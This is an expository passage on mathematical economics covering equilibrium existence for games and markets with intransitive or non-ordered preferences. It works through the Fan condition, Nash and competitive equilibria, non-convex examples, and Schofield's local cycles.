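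More recent work studies these equilibria with the tools of optimisation. In *Variational Reformulation of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Non-ordered Preferences*, Sultana and Valecha (2023) consider games like the one with the water tank, in which a single convex set describes all the jointly feasible profiles. Earlier methods gave each player a vector based on the gradient of their utility function or on the set of strategies with higher utility. Sultana and Valecha build the vector directly from Con Pᵢ(x), by averaging unit vectors that make an angle of at least 90° with every improvement.

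Putting the players' vectors side by side gives one long vector v. The problem is then to find a feasible profile x, and a v of this kind at x, such that no feasible move from x makes an angle of more than 90° with v. If the sets Pᵢ(x) are open, any solution is an equilibrium, because if player i had a feasible improvement, moving to it while the other players stay put would be a feasible move that makes an angle of more than 90° with v. For the farmers, v is (−1, −1). No feasible move from a division that empties the tank increases the total, so every such division solves the problem.

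A solution exists under the Fan condition and lower hemi-continuity if the feasible set is closed, convex and bounded. The set can also be unbounded if, for every profile far enough from the origin, some feasible profile closer to the origin contains an improvement for each player.

### Players with skew-symmetric preferences

If the players have SSB preferences over lotteries, the Fan condition holds automatically. Let φᵢ(yᵢ, x) be the margin by which player i prefers switching to the mixed strategy yᵢ over staying at xᵢ. It is the expected margin between the outcomes of two independent plays of the game, where player i uses yᵢ in the first and xᵢ in the second, and the others use the same mixed strategies in both. This margin is linear in yᵢ and zero when yᵢ = xᵢ, so the earlier half-space argument applies to Pᵢ(x).

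Following Kreweras, Fishburn and Rosenthal (1986) proved in *Noncooperative games and nontransitive preferences* that such a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies when each player has finitely many pure ones. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean describe the proof as mimicking one of Nash's, which uses only Brouwer's theorem. Roughly, at each profile x, every player adds weight to each pure strategy that beats xᵢ, in proportion to its margin, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some profile x unchanged. Suppose player i still had an improving pure strategy there. Since rescaling restores the original weights, the added weights must be proportional to them, so every pure strategy player i uses has a positive margin over xᵢ. The average of those margins, weighted by xᵢ, would then be positive, but that average is φᵢ(xᵢ,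 x), which is zero.

The last step in Nash's version of the proof uses the fact that a player's pure strategies cannot all have payoffs above their average. Skew-symmetry can replace this fact when players have no payoffs to average.

Suppose player 1 chooses one of the three objects in the unequal rock-paper-scissors cycle. Player 2 wins a prize for guessing the choice correctly, and player 1 does not care about the guess. There is no equilibrium in which player 1 picks an object for certain. In the only equilibrium, player 1 uses the maximal lottery, and player 2 guesses rock, the lottery's most likely outcome.

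Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean give another route to existence, which adds up the margins. Let

F(y, x) = φ₁(y₁, x) + … + φₙ(yₙ, x),

and say that y beats x if F(y, x) > 0. A profile is unbeaten under this relation exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. If one player has an improvement, changing only that player's strategy makes one term positive and leaves the others at zero, and if the sum is positive, at least one term is. Unlike the pooled relation, this one compares profiles in which several players have moved, so it has an open graph when the margins are continuous. Fan's original lemma then applies with no need for lower hemi-continuity.

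Adding the players' margins φᵢ works if each φᵢ is concave in yᵢ, as a linear function is. If each φᵢ is only quasi-concave, every Pᵢ(x) is still convex, but the sum may not be quasi-concave. The pooled relation doesn't add margins across players, so in finitely many dimensions it covers the quasi-concave case too.

Margins are also useful when payoffs jump, as they do in auctions when one bid overtakes another. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean give an example in which two players choose numbers from 0 to 1. Player 2 is indifferent between all outcomes. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 for choosing exactly 1, and a further 1 if player 2 chooses exactly 0. Because player 1's payoff jumps when player 2 moves away from 0, the game fails better-reply security, the condition in Philip Reny's 1999 theorem on discontinuous games. But the jump is the same whatever player 1 does, so choosing 1 always gives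 player 1 exactly 1 more than choosing any smaller number, and a version of Reny's condition that compares margins holds. The pooled argument also works here, since P₁(x) contains only the number 1 when player 1 chooses a smaller number and is empty otherwise, so P₁ has open lower sections.

Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer go further and replace preferences with choice rules, which pick the acceptable strategies from each menu, given what the other players do. These rules need not be based on a relation between pairs of options. One of their sets of conditions includes a close relative of the Fan condition. If z is a mixture of several strategies, the player must be willing to choose z from the segment joining z to at least one of them. SSB players and expected-utility players both satisfy their conditions.

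### Transitive players without an equilibrium

Transitivity is not sufficient for a Nash equilibrium either. Take matching pennies again, and let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose heads. The probability of a match is m = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose both players dislike leaving their own choice to chance:

- Player 1 maximises m + 0.1(2p − 1)².
- Player 2 maximises 1 − m + 0.1(2q − 1)².

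The extra term is 0.1 for a player who picks a side for certain and zero for one who mixes equally. Both players have continuous utility functions, so their preferences are complete and transitive.

For any fixed q, player 1's utility is a strictly convex function of p, so it is highest only at p = 0 or p = 1. The same is true of player 2, so any equilibrium must be in pure strategies. But at each of the four pure profiles, the loser has a utility of 0.1 and could get 1.1 by switching. The best replies therefore follow the same cycle as in the ordinary game, and there is no equilibrium.

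The Fan condition is the assumption that fails. When q = 1/2, player 1 gets 0.5 from mixing equally, more from any other p, and 0.6 from playing either heads or tails for certain. Player 1 therefore prefers points on both sides of p = 1/2 to p = 1/2 itself. Whenever q is between 0.3 and 0.7, player 1's utility falls and then rises as p increases. Outside that range, the wish to match is strong enough that utility only rises or only falls.

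Even a very slight dislike of mixing removes the equilibrium, because the utilities are still strictly convex when 0.1 is replaced with a smaller positive number. But a slight dislike changes the players' situation only slightly. When both mix equally, neither can gain more than the size of the extra term by changing strategy, so with a term of 0.001 they are within 0.001 of an equilibrium.

The players in this example care about mixing itself. Crawford (1990) shows in *Equilibrium without Independence* that Nash equilibrium can fail to exist even when players care only about their chances of receiving various sums of money, if they violate the independence axiom. This requires at least three possible sums. With only two, a player who prefers more money cares only about the probability of the larger sum, which is linear in their own mixing probability. With three or more, a player can be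 indifferent between two lotteries over money and yet prefer either to a coin toss between them. Crawford observes that people with strictly quasi-convex preferences, who always have this attitude, would pay a fee to avoid randomising.

Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies needs players who do not mind mixing, so it matters how common a dislike of mixing is. The evidence that Crawford reviews is not reassuring. Coombs and Huang asked people to rank two lotteries and a random mixture of them. Of the responses, 45% were inconsistent with indifference to mixing, and of these, 59% favoured the mixture and 41% disfavoured it. Three later experiments also found violations in both directions in roughly equal numbers. Some dislike of mixing is also to be expected in theory. An expected-utility maximiser who has to pack before a coin toss decides between the beach and the mountains would rather go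 to either for certain.

Crawford's remedy is an *equilibrium in beliefs*, in which the probabilities describe what each player expects the other to do, and no player has to randomize. In the matching-pennies example, each player can believe that the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails. Given that belief, heads for certain and tails for certain are both best replies, so each player's belief puts weight only on the other's best replies. Crawford proves that an equilibrium in beliefs exists without assuming independence, and that it coincides with Nash equilibrium when the players have quasi-concave preferences.

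Ruling out cycles does help here. The existence proof takes the convex hull of each player's best replies, so it fails if a player has none. A transitive player with continuous preferences always has a best reply, and so does an acyclic player whose preferences have open lower sections, by the Bergstrom–Walker theorem. But the agent with rock-paper-scissors preferences who also hates leaving things to chance has no best reply for anyone to form beliefs about.

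If players' preferences satisfy independence but not transitivity, an equilibrium always exists when each player has just two pure strategies, even if their preferences over profiles are cyclic, according to *Coalitional strategic games* (2022). The paper uses Hara and colleagues' representation of such preferences. Its result does not cover the matching-pennies players, who have two pure strategies each but violate independence. Under independence, a player who prefers heads to tails, given what the others do, prefers every increase in the probability of heads. All the improvements lie on one side, so the Fan condition holds. With three pure strategies the condition can fail, because a player who satisfies independence and has a rock-paper-scissors cycle always wants to shift probability from one strategy to the next in the cycle.

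Failures of transitivity can even restore an equilibrium. Basu and Pattanaik (2018), in *Nash equilibria of games when players' preferences are quasi-transitive*, study players whose strict preferences are transitive but whose indifference need not be, as in Border's coffee example. They give axioms under which these players have a Nash equilibrium. Some such axioms are needed, because the matching-pennies players have fully transitive preferences but no equilibrium.

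Now suppose that the same two players do not notice gains in utility of 0.1 or less. Each strictly prefers one strategy to another only if it is better by more than 0.1, so strict preference is still transitive but indifference is not. When both players mix equally, the most either can gain by switching is 0.1, so the profile is now an equilibrium.

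## Market equilibrium with intransitive consumers

In a market, what each consumer can afford depends on what others demand, because demand affects prices. Suppose there is a fixed supply of goods and no production. Each consumer i starts with a bundle of goods eᵢ, called their endowment. At prices p, a bundle x costs p·x, the sum of price times quantity over all goods. The consumer's income is p·eᵢ, and their budget set contains every bundle that costs no more than this income.

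A competitive equilibrium consists of prices p and a bundle xᵢ for each consumer such that:

- each consumer can afford xᵢ,
- no bundle they can afford is in Pᵢ(xᵢ), and
- for every good, the amounts in the bundles add up to the total endowment.

This definition uses only preferred sets, so it makes sense for consumers who have no utility function. Gale and Mas-Colell (1977) write in *On the Role of Complete, Transitive Preferences in Equilibrium Theory* that few real people would pass the usual test of rationality. Their example is someone who avoids deciding between a picnic next Sunday and a televised football game because they have no clear preference.

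### Demand without transitivity

When all prices are positive, the budget set is compact and convex. By Fan's theorem, a consumer whose preferences satisfy the Fan condition and have open lower sections therefore has at least one unbeaten bundle in that set. Hugo Sonnenschein used this approach in 1971 to show that intransitive consumers can have a demand.

However, the unbeaten bundles need not form a convex set. HET Website gives an example on the interval from 0 to 1, read here as the share of income that someone spends on food. They prefer every larger share to any share strictly between 0 and 1/2, and every smaller share to any share strictly between 1/2 and 1. They prefer no other share to 0, 1/2 or 1, so their demand consists of these three separate points.

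This is a problem for the older existence proofs, which apply Kakutani's theorem to total demand and so need each consumer's demand to be a convex set. Sonnenschein avoided it by assuming strong convexity, which means that if two different bundles are both at least as good as z, every mixture of them is strictly better than z. With complete preferences, this makes demand unique. If a consumer's demand contained two different bundles, each would be at least as good as the other, so a mixture of them would be affordable and strictly better than both.

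In 1974, Wayne Shafer showed that a skew-symmetric function can replace the utility function of a consumer with complete, continuous and strictly convex preferences. Like the margin φ in SSB preferences, this function is positive when the consumer prefers the first bundle to the second, but it does not have to be linear.

### Prices as an extra player

Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 1974 that a competitive equilibrium exists without complete or transitive preferences, even if demand is not convex. Gale and Mas-Colell gave another proof in *An equilibrium existence theorem for a general model without ordered preferences* (1975). The result also follows from Shafer and Sonnenschein's theorem on generalised games, which works directly with preferences instead of demand.

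Assume that each consumer owns some of every good and always prefers having more of any good. Assume also that Pᵢ has an open graph and satisfies the Fan condition, and that a consumer who prefers y to x prefers every mixture of the two to x.

We turn the market into a game by adding a player who chooses the prices p, which must be non-negative and sum to one. Let z list the excess demand for each good, which is the total amount in the consumers' bundles minus the total endowment. The price player wants p·z to be as large as possible. If consumers want five more loaves of bread than there are and three fewer bottles of wine, the price player would choose a price of 1 for bread and 0 for wine.

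Each consumer chooses from their budget set, but cannot take more than twice the total supply of any good. Without this cap, the budget set would be unbounded when some good was free. The game satisfies the assumptions of Shafer and Sonnenschein's theorem, so it has an equilibrium. It remains to show that this is also an equilibrium of the market:

1. **No good is in excess demand.** Since nobody spends more than their income, p·z is at most zero. If some good were in excess demand, the price player could make p·z positive by giving that good a price of 1 and all the others a price of 0.
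2. **The cap makes no difference.** By step 1, nobody has more than the total supply of any good, so everyone is below the cap. If a consumer preferred an affordable bundle above the cap, they would also prefer a mixture that was mostly their current bundle. That mixture would be affordable and below the cap, so they would not be in equilibrium.
3. **Every market clears.** If a consumer had money left over, or if some good were free, they could get more of something. So every price is positive and everyone spends all their income, which makes p·z exactly zero. Since no good is in excess demand, none can be in excess supply either.

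The proof requires each consumer to own some of every good so that budget sets vary continuously with prices. For example, someone who owns only apples can't afford more apples than they already have while the price of apples is positive, but can take as many as the cap allows once the price is zero. *The Classical Theorem on Existence of Competitive Equilibrium* (McKenzie, 1981) drops both transitivity and the traditional assumption that each consumer could survive without trading.

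### A single relation for the whole market

Pooling improvements, as for Nash equilibrium, gives a single relation of the kind in Bergstrom's *The Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in the Absence of Transitivity*, whose maximal elements are competitive equilibria. The options are complete descriptions of the market, each giving the prices and every consumer's bundle, with the same cap as before. One description beats another if they differ only in one player's choice and the change is an improvement of one of these kinds:

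- The price player increases the value of the current excess demand.
- A consumer who cannot afford their current bundle switches to any bundle that costs less than their income.
- A consumer who can afford their current bundle switches to one that they prefer and that costs less than their income.

Each player's improvements satisfy the Fan condition. In the second case, for example, an unaffordable bundle cannot be an average of affordable ones. The improvements are also lower hemi-continuous, because a bundle that costs strictly less than a consumer's income is still affordable after a small change in prices. Some description of the market is therefore unbeaten, by the pooling argument for games.

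In that description, every consumer is within their budget, since otherwise they could switch to an empty bundle. No one prefers another affordable bundle below the cap. If they did, they would also prefer a slightly smaller version, which would cost less than their income. The three steps above then show that the market is in equilibrium.

This method does not need the assumption about mixtures. If a consumer prefers y to x but does not prefer the mixtures of y and x to x, we can add those mixtures to Pᵢ(x). The enlarged preference may not have an open graph, but it is still lower hemi-continuous. It also satisfies the Fan condition, because x is an average of the added mixtures only if it is an average of the original bundles in Pᵢ(x).

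### What demand theory loses

Economists use choices to test whether a consumer could have a utility function. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that someone who buys x when they could afford y never buys y when they could afford x. The strong axiom also rules out longer cycles. Suppose someone has £2 a week and buys one jar of tea, coffee or cocoa:

| Week | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa | Purchase |
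| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £2 | £1 | £3 | Tea |
| 2 | £3 | £2 | £1 | Coffee |
| 3 | £1 | £3 | £2 | Cocoa |

A shopper chooses tea over coffee in week 1, coffee over cocoa in week 2, and cocoa over tea in week 3. These choices satisfy the weak axiom because the shopper never reverses a choice between two products when both are affordable. But they violate the strong axiom, so the shopper's strict preferences cannot be transitive.

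Quah (2000) shows in *Weak Axiomatic Demand Theory* that, under mild conditions, any demand function that satisfies the weak axiom comes from some preference, which may be intransitive. Quah compares what each bundle costs when the consumer buys the other, with income held fixed. If tea costs £3 in the week the consumer buys coffee, and coffee costs £1 in the week they buy tea, we infer that they prefer tea to coffee. The same comparison puts coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea. This rule agrees with the consumer's choices because if they buy y when x is affordable, the weak axiom implies that y is unaffordable when they buy x. Quah then enlarges the preferred sets to make them convex.

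The second property lost without transitivity is the symmetry of the Slutsky matrix. The entry for goods j and k is the rate at which demand for j changes when the price of k rises and the consumer receives just enough extra income to afford their old bundle. With a smooth utility function, the entry for j and k equals the entry for k and j.

Balasko and Tvede give an example of an intransitive consumer for whom this fails. The consumer spends equal amounts on goods 1 and 2, and spends a fraction 1/(1 + s) of their income on good 3, where

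s = √(p₁/p₂) + √(p₂/p₁).

At prices of 4, 1 and 1 and an income of 14, they buy 1.25 units of good 1, 5 of good 2 and 4 of good 3. The Slutsky entry for the effect of good 3's price on demand for good 1 is 5/14, while the entry for the effect of good 1's price on demand for good 3 is only 2/14.

When preferences are intransitive, the usual measure of a consumer's gain from several price changes can depend on the order in which the effects of the changes are added up.

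For economists who study whole markets, these losses matter less than they might seem to. Quah points out that market demand can violate the strong axiom even if every consumer maximises utility. Tests on aggregate data also give much less support to the symmetry of the Slutsky matrix than to its negative semi-definiteness, which is closely related to the weak axiom.

The weak axiom is enough for some important results. For example, Balasko and Tvede prove that if the endowments are equilibrium bundles at prices p, there is no other equilibrium. Suppose there were one in which some consumers traded. Each of them could have kept their endowment, so by the weak axiom their new bundle costs more than their endowment at p. Together, the new bundles would then cost more than the endowments, which is impossible because both contain the same total amount of each good.

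### Judging welfare

An equilibrium with intransitive consumers is still efficient in the sense that no redistribution of the goods would give every consumer a bundle they prefer. Each preferred bundle would cost more than the consumer's income, so together the bundles would cost more than the total endowment is worth.

It is harder to say whether a policy that moves the market from one equilibrium to another makes a consumer better off. If the consumer prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z, we cannot give the three bundles welfare levels that match these preferences.

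Nishimura (2012), in *The transitive core*, proposes a ranking that keeps only some of the consumer's comparisons. It ranks x at least as high as y if replacing y with x never makes a comparison with a third option less favourable. More precisely, everything at least as good as x must also be at least as good as y, and x must be at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. This ranking is transitive, but in the earlier apartment example it leaves the three apartments in the cycle unranked, so it doesn't help Thoma choose among them. It would rank all three above a fourth apartment that Thoma liked less than each of them.

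### Transitive consumers without an equilibrium

The existence proof still needs convexity, and transitivity cannot replace it. Le Van and Pham (2025), in *Equilibrium with non-convex preferences*, study an economy with two goods and two consumers, A and B, who have these utility functions:

- A: ln c₁ + ln c₂
- B: c₁²/2 + D ln c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of the two goods, and D is a positive number that measures how much B cares about good 2. Both consumers have complete and transitive preferences. But each extra unit of good 1 is worth more to B than the last, so B tends to want either a lot of good 1 or none. Le Van and Pham suggest thinking of good 1 as leisure activities and good 2 as health.

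Suppose A starts with one unit of each good, B starts with 0.8 units of good 1 and one unit of good 2, and D = 0.9. Let the price of good 1 be 1 and the price of good 2 be p. A spends half their income on each good, so A's demand for good 1 is (1 + p)/2. B's income is w = 0.8 + p. When p is below about 1.30, B buys no good 1. When p is above this, B buys

(w + √(w² − 3.6))/2

units of it. At the switching point, B is indifferent between the two.

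| Price of good 2 | A's demand for good 1 | B's demand for good 1 | Total demand | Supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 1.30 | 1.15 | 0 or 1.50 | 1.15 or 2.65 | 1.80 |
| 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.80 | 3.05 | 1.80 |

Each consumer's demand for good 1 stays the same or rises as p rises. Total demand is therefore at most 1.15 when p is below the switching point and at least 2.65 when p is above it. It is never 1.80, so there is no equilibrium.

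To clear the market at the switching point, B would have to buy 0.65 units of good 1. This bundle is a weighted average of the two extreme bundles, and B prefers each of them to it, so the Fan condition fails there.

Le Van and Pham show that such failures can occur over a range of parameter values. If both consumers start with the same amount e of each good, there is no equilibrium whenever √D/e is between 0.9 and 1.8. An equilibrium does exist if D is large enough, in which case B buys no good 1, or small enough, in which case B buys some of both goods. Giving A enough of either good also restores equilibrium, but in the example above, giving B a very large amount of good 2 does not.

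### Many consumers

Suppose there are 100 copies of A and 100 copies of B. At the switching point, each copy of B is indifferent between buying 1.50 units of good 1 and buying none, so they don't all have to choose the same bundle. If 43 of them buy good 1 and 57 do not, total demand for it is about 179.8 units and supply is 180, so the market almost clears even though no copy of B chooses a bundle between the two.

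As the number of consumers grows, the possible averages fill the gap between the two extremes. Ross Starr proved in 1969 that a large enough finite economy has an approximate equilibrium of this kind. Robert Aumann had proved in 1966 that an exact equilibrium exists with a continuum of consumers, where each is a negligible part of the market. Le Van and Pham explain that the key step in Aumann's proof is showing that the aggregate preferred set is convex even when individual preferred sets are not. In the example, 43.1% of the B consumers would buy good 1 and the market would clear exactly.

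Yamazaki's *An Equilibrium Existence Theorem without Convexity Assumptions* (1978) extends this approach to large economies where the sets of possible bundles are not convex either, for example because people can only buy whole cars.

But having many consumers does not restore equilibrium if the individual consumers have no demand. Suppose a household of three votes by majority on how to divide its income between three goods, and each member judges a plan by its distance from their ideal one. If the ideal plans form a triangle, every plan loses to some other plan, as with the voters on the disc. An economy with a million such households has no equilibrium, because averaging across households only helps when each one has at least one unbeaten bundle.

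### Infinitely many goods and unlimited trades

If we count bread today and bread tomorrow as different goods, an economy with no final date has infinitely many goods. A cap on quantities then no longer guarantees compactness in the usual sense. For example, there are infinitely many bundles that contain one loaf on a single day and nothing else, and they are all the same distance apart, so no sequence of different ones converges.

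Yannelis and Prabhakar show that their theorem on generalised games still applies if the strategy sets are compact in the weak topology, a looser notion of closeness. In this topology, the single-loaf bundles approach the empty bundle as the loaf's date gets later. But preferences must have open lower sections in the same topology, so a consumer who prefers some bundle y to nothing must also prefer y to a loaf that arrives late enough.

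Financial markets can lack compactness even with finitely many goods. A trader who sells an asset short holds a negative amount of it, so without a limit on short sales, one trader can hold ever larger amounts while another owes them. Most work on such markets rules out arbitrage, using conditions that rely on transitive preferences. Won and Yannelis (2008), in *Equilibrium theory with unbounded consumption sets and non-ordered preferences*, prove that an equilibrium exists without assuming transitivity or completeness. Their simplest theorem assumes only that preferences are suitably continuous, satisfy the Fan condition and are never satiated, and that the feasible allocations in which no trader's endowment lies in Con Pᵢ(x) are bounded.

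They also give an example that needs a weaker condition than this bound. Two traders start with nothing and can hold any positive or negative amounts of two goods. When they hold nothing, each prefers only bundles with positive amounts of both goods. Once they hold anything else, trader 1 wants only more of good 2, and trader 2 wants only more of good 1. Trader 1 prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0) and (−1, 2) to (1, 1), but not (−1, 2) to (0, 0).

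Trader 1 could owe any amount of good 1 in exchange for any amount of good 2 without either trader preferring their initial position, so the relevant allocations are unbounded. There is still an equilibrium in which nobody trades, because at any positive prices a bundle with positive amounts of both goods costs more than zero, and neither trader has any income.

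## How local breaches of the condition produce cycles

The Fan condition fails at the centre of the three-voter disc and at 0 in the x² example, but only the first breach comes with a cycle. To distinguish such cases, Schofield studied preferences over very small moves. This work became the 1984 journal version of *Existence of Equilibrium on a Manifold*.

### From preferred sets to preferred directions

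For each option x, let H(x) be the set of directions in which a small move from x is an improvement. Schofield calls H a preference field. If the options are places on a map, P(x) is a set of places, while H(x) is a set of compass directions. The length of a vector does not matter, so if v belongs to H(x), every positive multiple of v does too.

For an agent with a smooth utility function, H(x) contains the directions in which utility rises at a positive rate at x. These are the directions at less than 90° to the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Where the gradient is zero, H(x) is empty. For example, if utility is x², the slope at 0 is zero, so H(0) is empty even though the agent prefers every other number to 0. H(0.5) contains only the upward direction, although the agent also prefers −1 to 0.5.

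A field therefore leaves out some information in P. In the thermostat example, the agent prefers 18.5 degrees to 16.5, but no small move from 16.5 is an improvement. No small move from any other setting is an improvement either, so H is empty everywhere and the cycle through 16.5, 18.5 and 22.5 does not appear in it.

The results below assume that the field is continuous in the following sense. If v is an improving direction at x, then every direction close enough to v is an improving direction at every point close enough to x. This assumption implies what Schofield calls S-continuity.

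We count only improvements at a positive rate so that the field is continuous. Without this restriction, H(0) would contain both directions, since any move away from 0 raises x². The downward direction would then be an improvement at 0 but not at any positive number, however small.

### The local Fan condition

The local Fan condition at x is that 0 is not in Con H(x), where 0 stands for not moving. This means that no combination of improving moves cancels out. The condition holds automatically when H(x) is empty.

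When the field is continuous and H(x) is not empty, the condition holds exactly when some direction d makes an acute angle with every improving direction. Schofield calls such a field half-open at x, because all the improving directions lie in an open half-space.

To see why the two are equivalent, suppose first that d exists. Every improving direction then has a positive component along d. Every weighted average of improving directions does too, so none is 0. Conversely, suppose that 0 is not in Con H(x). In two dimensions, some line through 0 (in three, a plane) has all of Con H(x) on one side or on the line itself. Continuity makes Con H(x) an open set, so it cannot touch the line without crossing it. The direction perpendicular to the line, pointing towards Con H(x), therefore makes an acute angle with every improving direction.

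The equivalence can fail without continuity. Suppose someone wants to go north and uses east only to break ties, so that a move is an improvement if it has any northward component or goes exactly east. No combination of these moves cancels out, but no direction makes an acute angle with all of them. Only due north makes an acute angle with every move that has a northward component, and due north is at a right angle to east.

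Schofield (2011), in *Topology and Social Choice*, calls d a direction gradient. It partly serves as a utility gradient for an agent who may have no utility function, since every small improvement moves the agent some distance in the direction d.

### Building a cycle from small steps

Now suppose that the local condition fails at x. There are then improving directions v₁, …, vᵣ and positive weights λ₁, …, λᵣ such that

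λ₁v₁ + … + λᵣvᵣ = 0.

Let ε be a small positive number. Starting at x, the agent moves by ελ₁v₁, then by ελ₂v₂, and so on up to ελᵣvᵣ. These moves add up to zero, so the last one returns the agent to x.

The path stays close to x when ε is small. By continuity, each vⱼ remains an improving direction at every point near x. If ε is small enough, the agent therefore moves in an improving direction along the whole path but returns to x. Since ε can be as small as we like, every neighbourhood of x contains a cycle through x, which we call a local cycle.

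At the centre of the three-voter disc, each voter favours the directions within 90° of their own ideal point. If we measure angles anticlockwise from the positive horizontal axis, each pair of voters agrees on the following directions:

| Pair of voters | Directions that both favour | Middle direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann and Cara | 0° to 60° | 30° |
| Ann and Ben | 120° to 180° | 150° |
| Ben and Cara | 240° to 300° | 270° |

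H at the centre consists of these three wedges, without their edges. Equal steps along the middle of each wedge cancel out, so the local condition fails. Steps of length 0.1 in these directions take the committee round a small triangle. The table gives the squared distance from each corner to each voter's ideal point.

| Position | Ann | Ben | Cara | Voters who supported the move here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
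| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Ben and Cara |
| (0.087, 0.05) | 0.91 | 1.21 | 0.91 | Ann and Cara |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.81 | 1.11 | 1.11 | Ann and Ben |

With steps of 0.001, the same pairs would support the same moves. The earlier cycle through a, b and c stayed more than half a radius from the centre, but this one can be as small as we like.

We can also see the failure by looking for a direction gradient. A direction makes an acute angle with everything that Ann and Cara both favour if it lies between the directions of their ideal points, 330° and 90°. The corresponding range is 90° to 210° for Ann and Ben, and 210° to 330° for Ben and Cara. Any two ranges share one direction, but no direction is in all three.

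Schofield calls these ranges dual cones and notes a parallel with markets. Graciela Chichilnisky proved that a competitive equilibrium exists exactly when the traders' dual cones share a direction.

The construction requires a breach among improving directions, which an ordinary breach of the Fan condition does not always provide. It does provide one if every improvement, however distant, starts with a small improvement, meaning that the direction from x to y belongs to H(x) whenever the agent prefers y to x. In that case, suppose x is a weighted average of options y₁, …, yₙ that the agent prefers to x. The moves from x to these options, with the same weights, add up to zero. The local condition therefore fails at x, and x has local cycles.

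The voters on the disc satisfy this requirement. If Ann's ideal point is nearer to y than to x, the committee's position gets closer to her ideal point as soon as it starts moving straight from x towards y. The agent who prefers larger squares does not satisfy the requirement, because at 0.5 they prefer −1, but moving towards −1 makes them worse off at first. At 0.5, the local condition holds but the Fan condition fails.

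### Where local cycles can occur

If some improving directions cancel out at x, continuity implies that the same directions are improving at nearby points. The local condition therefore fails at those points too, so the set of points where it fails is open.

Schofield's theorem compares this set with the set of points that have local cycles. It states that, for suitably continuous fields:

- every point at which the local condition fails has local cycles, and
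- every point that has local cycles is in the closure of the set where the condition fails, meaning that the condition fails either at the point itself or at points arbitrarily close to it.

The three voters show why the theorem has to refer to nearby points. At (0, −0.5), the midpoint of the side between Ben's and Cara's ideal points, Ben and Cara want to move in opposite directions along the side. No direction improves the outcome for both of them, so any majority has to include Ann, who wants to move up. Every direction that improves the outcome for a majority therefore has an upward component, and the local condition holds.

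But this point has local cycles, because the condition fails immediately above it, inside the triangle. For any small distance δ, the committee can make these moves:

1. Right by δ and up by δ, with the support of Ann and Cara.
2. Left by δ and up by δ, with the support of Ann and Ben.
3. Down by 2δ, with the support of Ben and Cara, who are both closer to the midpoint of the side than to any point directly above it.

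In a plane, x has no local cycles if the local condition holds at x and everywhere near it. Let v be an improving direction at x. By continuity, v is also improving at every point near x. The opposite direction, −v, is then neither improving nor a weighted average of improving directions at any of those points, because v would cancel it out. But a closed path in a plane has to face every direction, either while moving or while turning a corner. (If the path crosses itself, this is true of one of its loops.) A local cycle would therefore have to face −v at some point near x, which is impossible because −v would have to be either an improving direction there or a weighted average of the two improving directions the path turns between.

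In three dimensions, a closed path can avoid facing −v, so the second half of the theorem may not hold. Suppose someone's preferences depend on their money, the compost stored in their house and the house's temperature. When the house is y degrees warmer than 15 degrees, they want y pounds for each extra kilogram of compost they take in, and would pay up to y pounds to get rid of one. Temperature affects their preferences only in this way. A small change is an improvement if the pounds they gain exceed y times the kilograms they take in. Each H(x) is therefore an open half-space, so the local condition holds everywhere.

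Starting with the house at 15 degrees, this person would willingly:

1. take in 1 kg of compost for 1p,
2. turn the heating up by one degree for 1p,
3. pay 3p to have the compost removed (they would pay anything up to £1), and
4. turn the heating back down for 1p.

If they make each change gradually, they are better off at every moment, yet end up with the same money, compost and temperature as before. The loop can be as small as we like. With a hundredth of the compost and a hundredth of a degree, it works with payments one ten-thousandth the size. A utility maximiser who minds compost more in a warm house would want compensation for turning up the heating while the compost was there, but this person asks for almost nothing.

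Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, calls closed paths of this kind Ville curves, after Jean Ville, who studied them in 1946. According to the abstract of Schofield's paper, the local condition is equivalent to the absence of local cycles. If local cycles include small Ville curves, the equivalence holds in one or two dimensions but needs a further assumption in three or more.

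The further assumption is strong. Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, show that a consumer has no Ville curves exactly when their behaviour satisfies the Slutsky symmetry conditions, which Balasko and Tvede's intransitive consumer violates. Hosoya studies consumers whose improving directions form a half-space at every bundle, under a mild continuity assumption. With two goods, such a consumer never has a Ville curve. With three or more, the consumer has no Ville curve exactly when they have a utility function whose indifference surfaces fit the half-spaces. This case is so exceptional that an arbitrarily small change in the consumer's valuations can create a Ville curve.

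The first half of the theorem does not depend on any of this, because the construction from cancelling steps works in any number of dimensions.

### Points with no improving direction

If the local condition holds everywhere on a compact convex menu, some option has no improving direction that stays on the menu. Schofield calls such an option a critical optimum. So when a continuous field has no critical optimum, the local condition fails somewhere and there are local cycles.

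The result follows from Fan's theorem. Under a new relation, let y beat x whenever the direction from x to y belongs to H(x). If x were a weighted average of options that beat it, the directions from x to those options would cancel out, which the local condition rules out. The new relation therefore satisfies the Fan condition, and it has open lower sections because the field is continuous. By the theorem, there is some x that nothing beats. No point on the menu then lies in an improving direction from x, so x is a critical optimum.

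A critical optimum need not be a good option. On the interval from −1 to 1, the agent with utility x² has three critical optima. Two are the best options, −1 and 1, where the only improving direction leads out of the interval. The third is the worst option, 0, where the slope is zero.

A critical optimum can also be a saddle, like the top of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but rises along the ridge on either side. The function x² − y² has a saddle at (0, 0), rising along the x-axis and falling along the y-axis. Its gradient there is zero, so H is empty.

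A critical optimum is unbeaten if, whenever y is preferred to x, small steps from x towards y are also preferred to x, as they are for the voters. Anything that beat a critical optimum would then lie in an improving direction from it, and it has none. SSB preferences over lotteries also meet this requirement. The margin of a mixture of p and q over p is proportional to the margin of q over p, so if q beats p, any small step from p towards q is an improvement. For agents with these preferences, the critical optima are exactly the maximal lotteries.

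### Circles, spheres and the Euler characteristic

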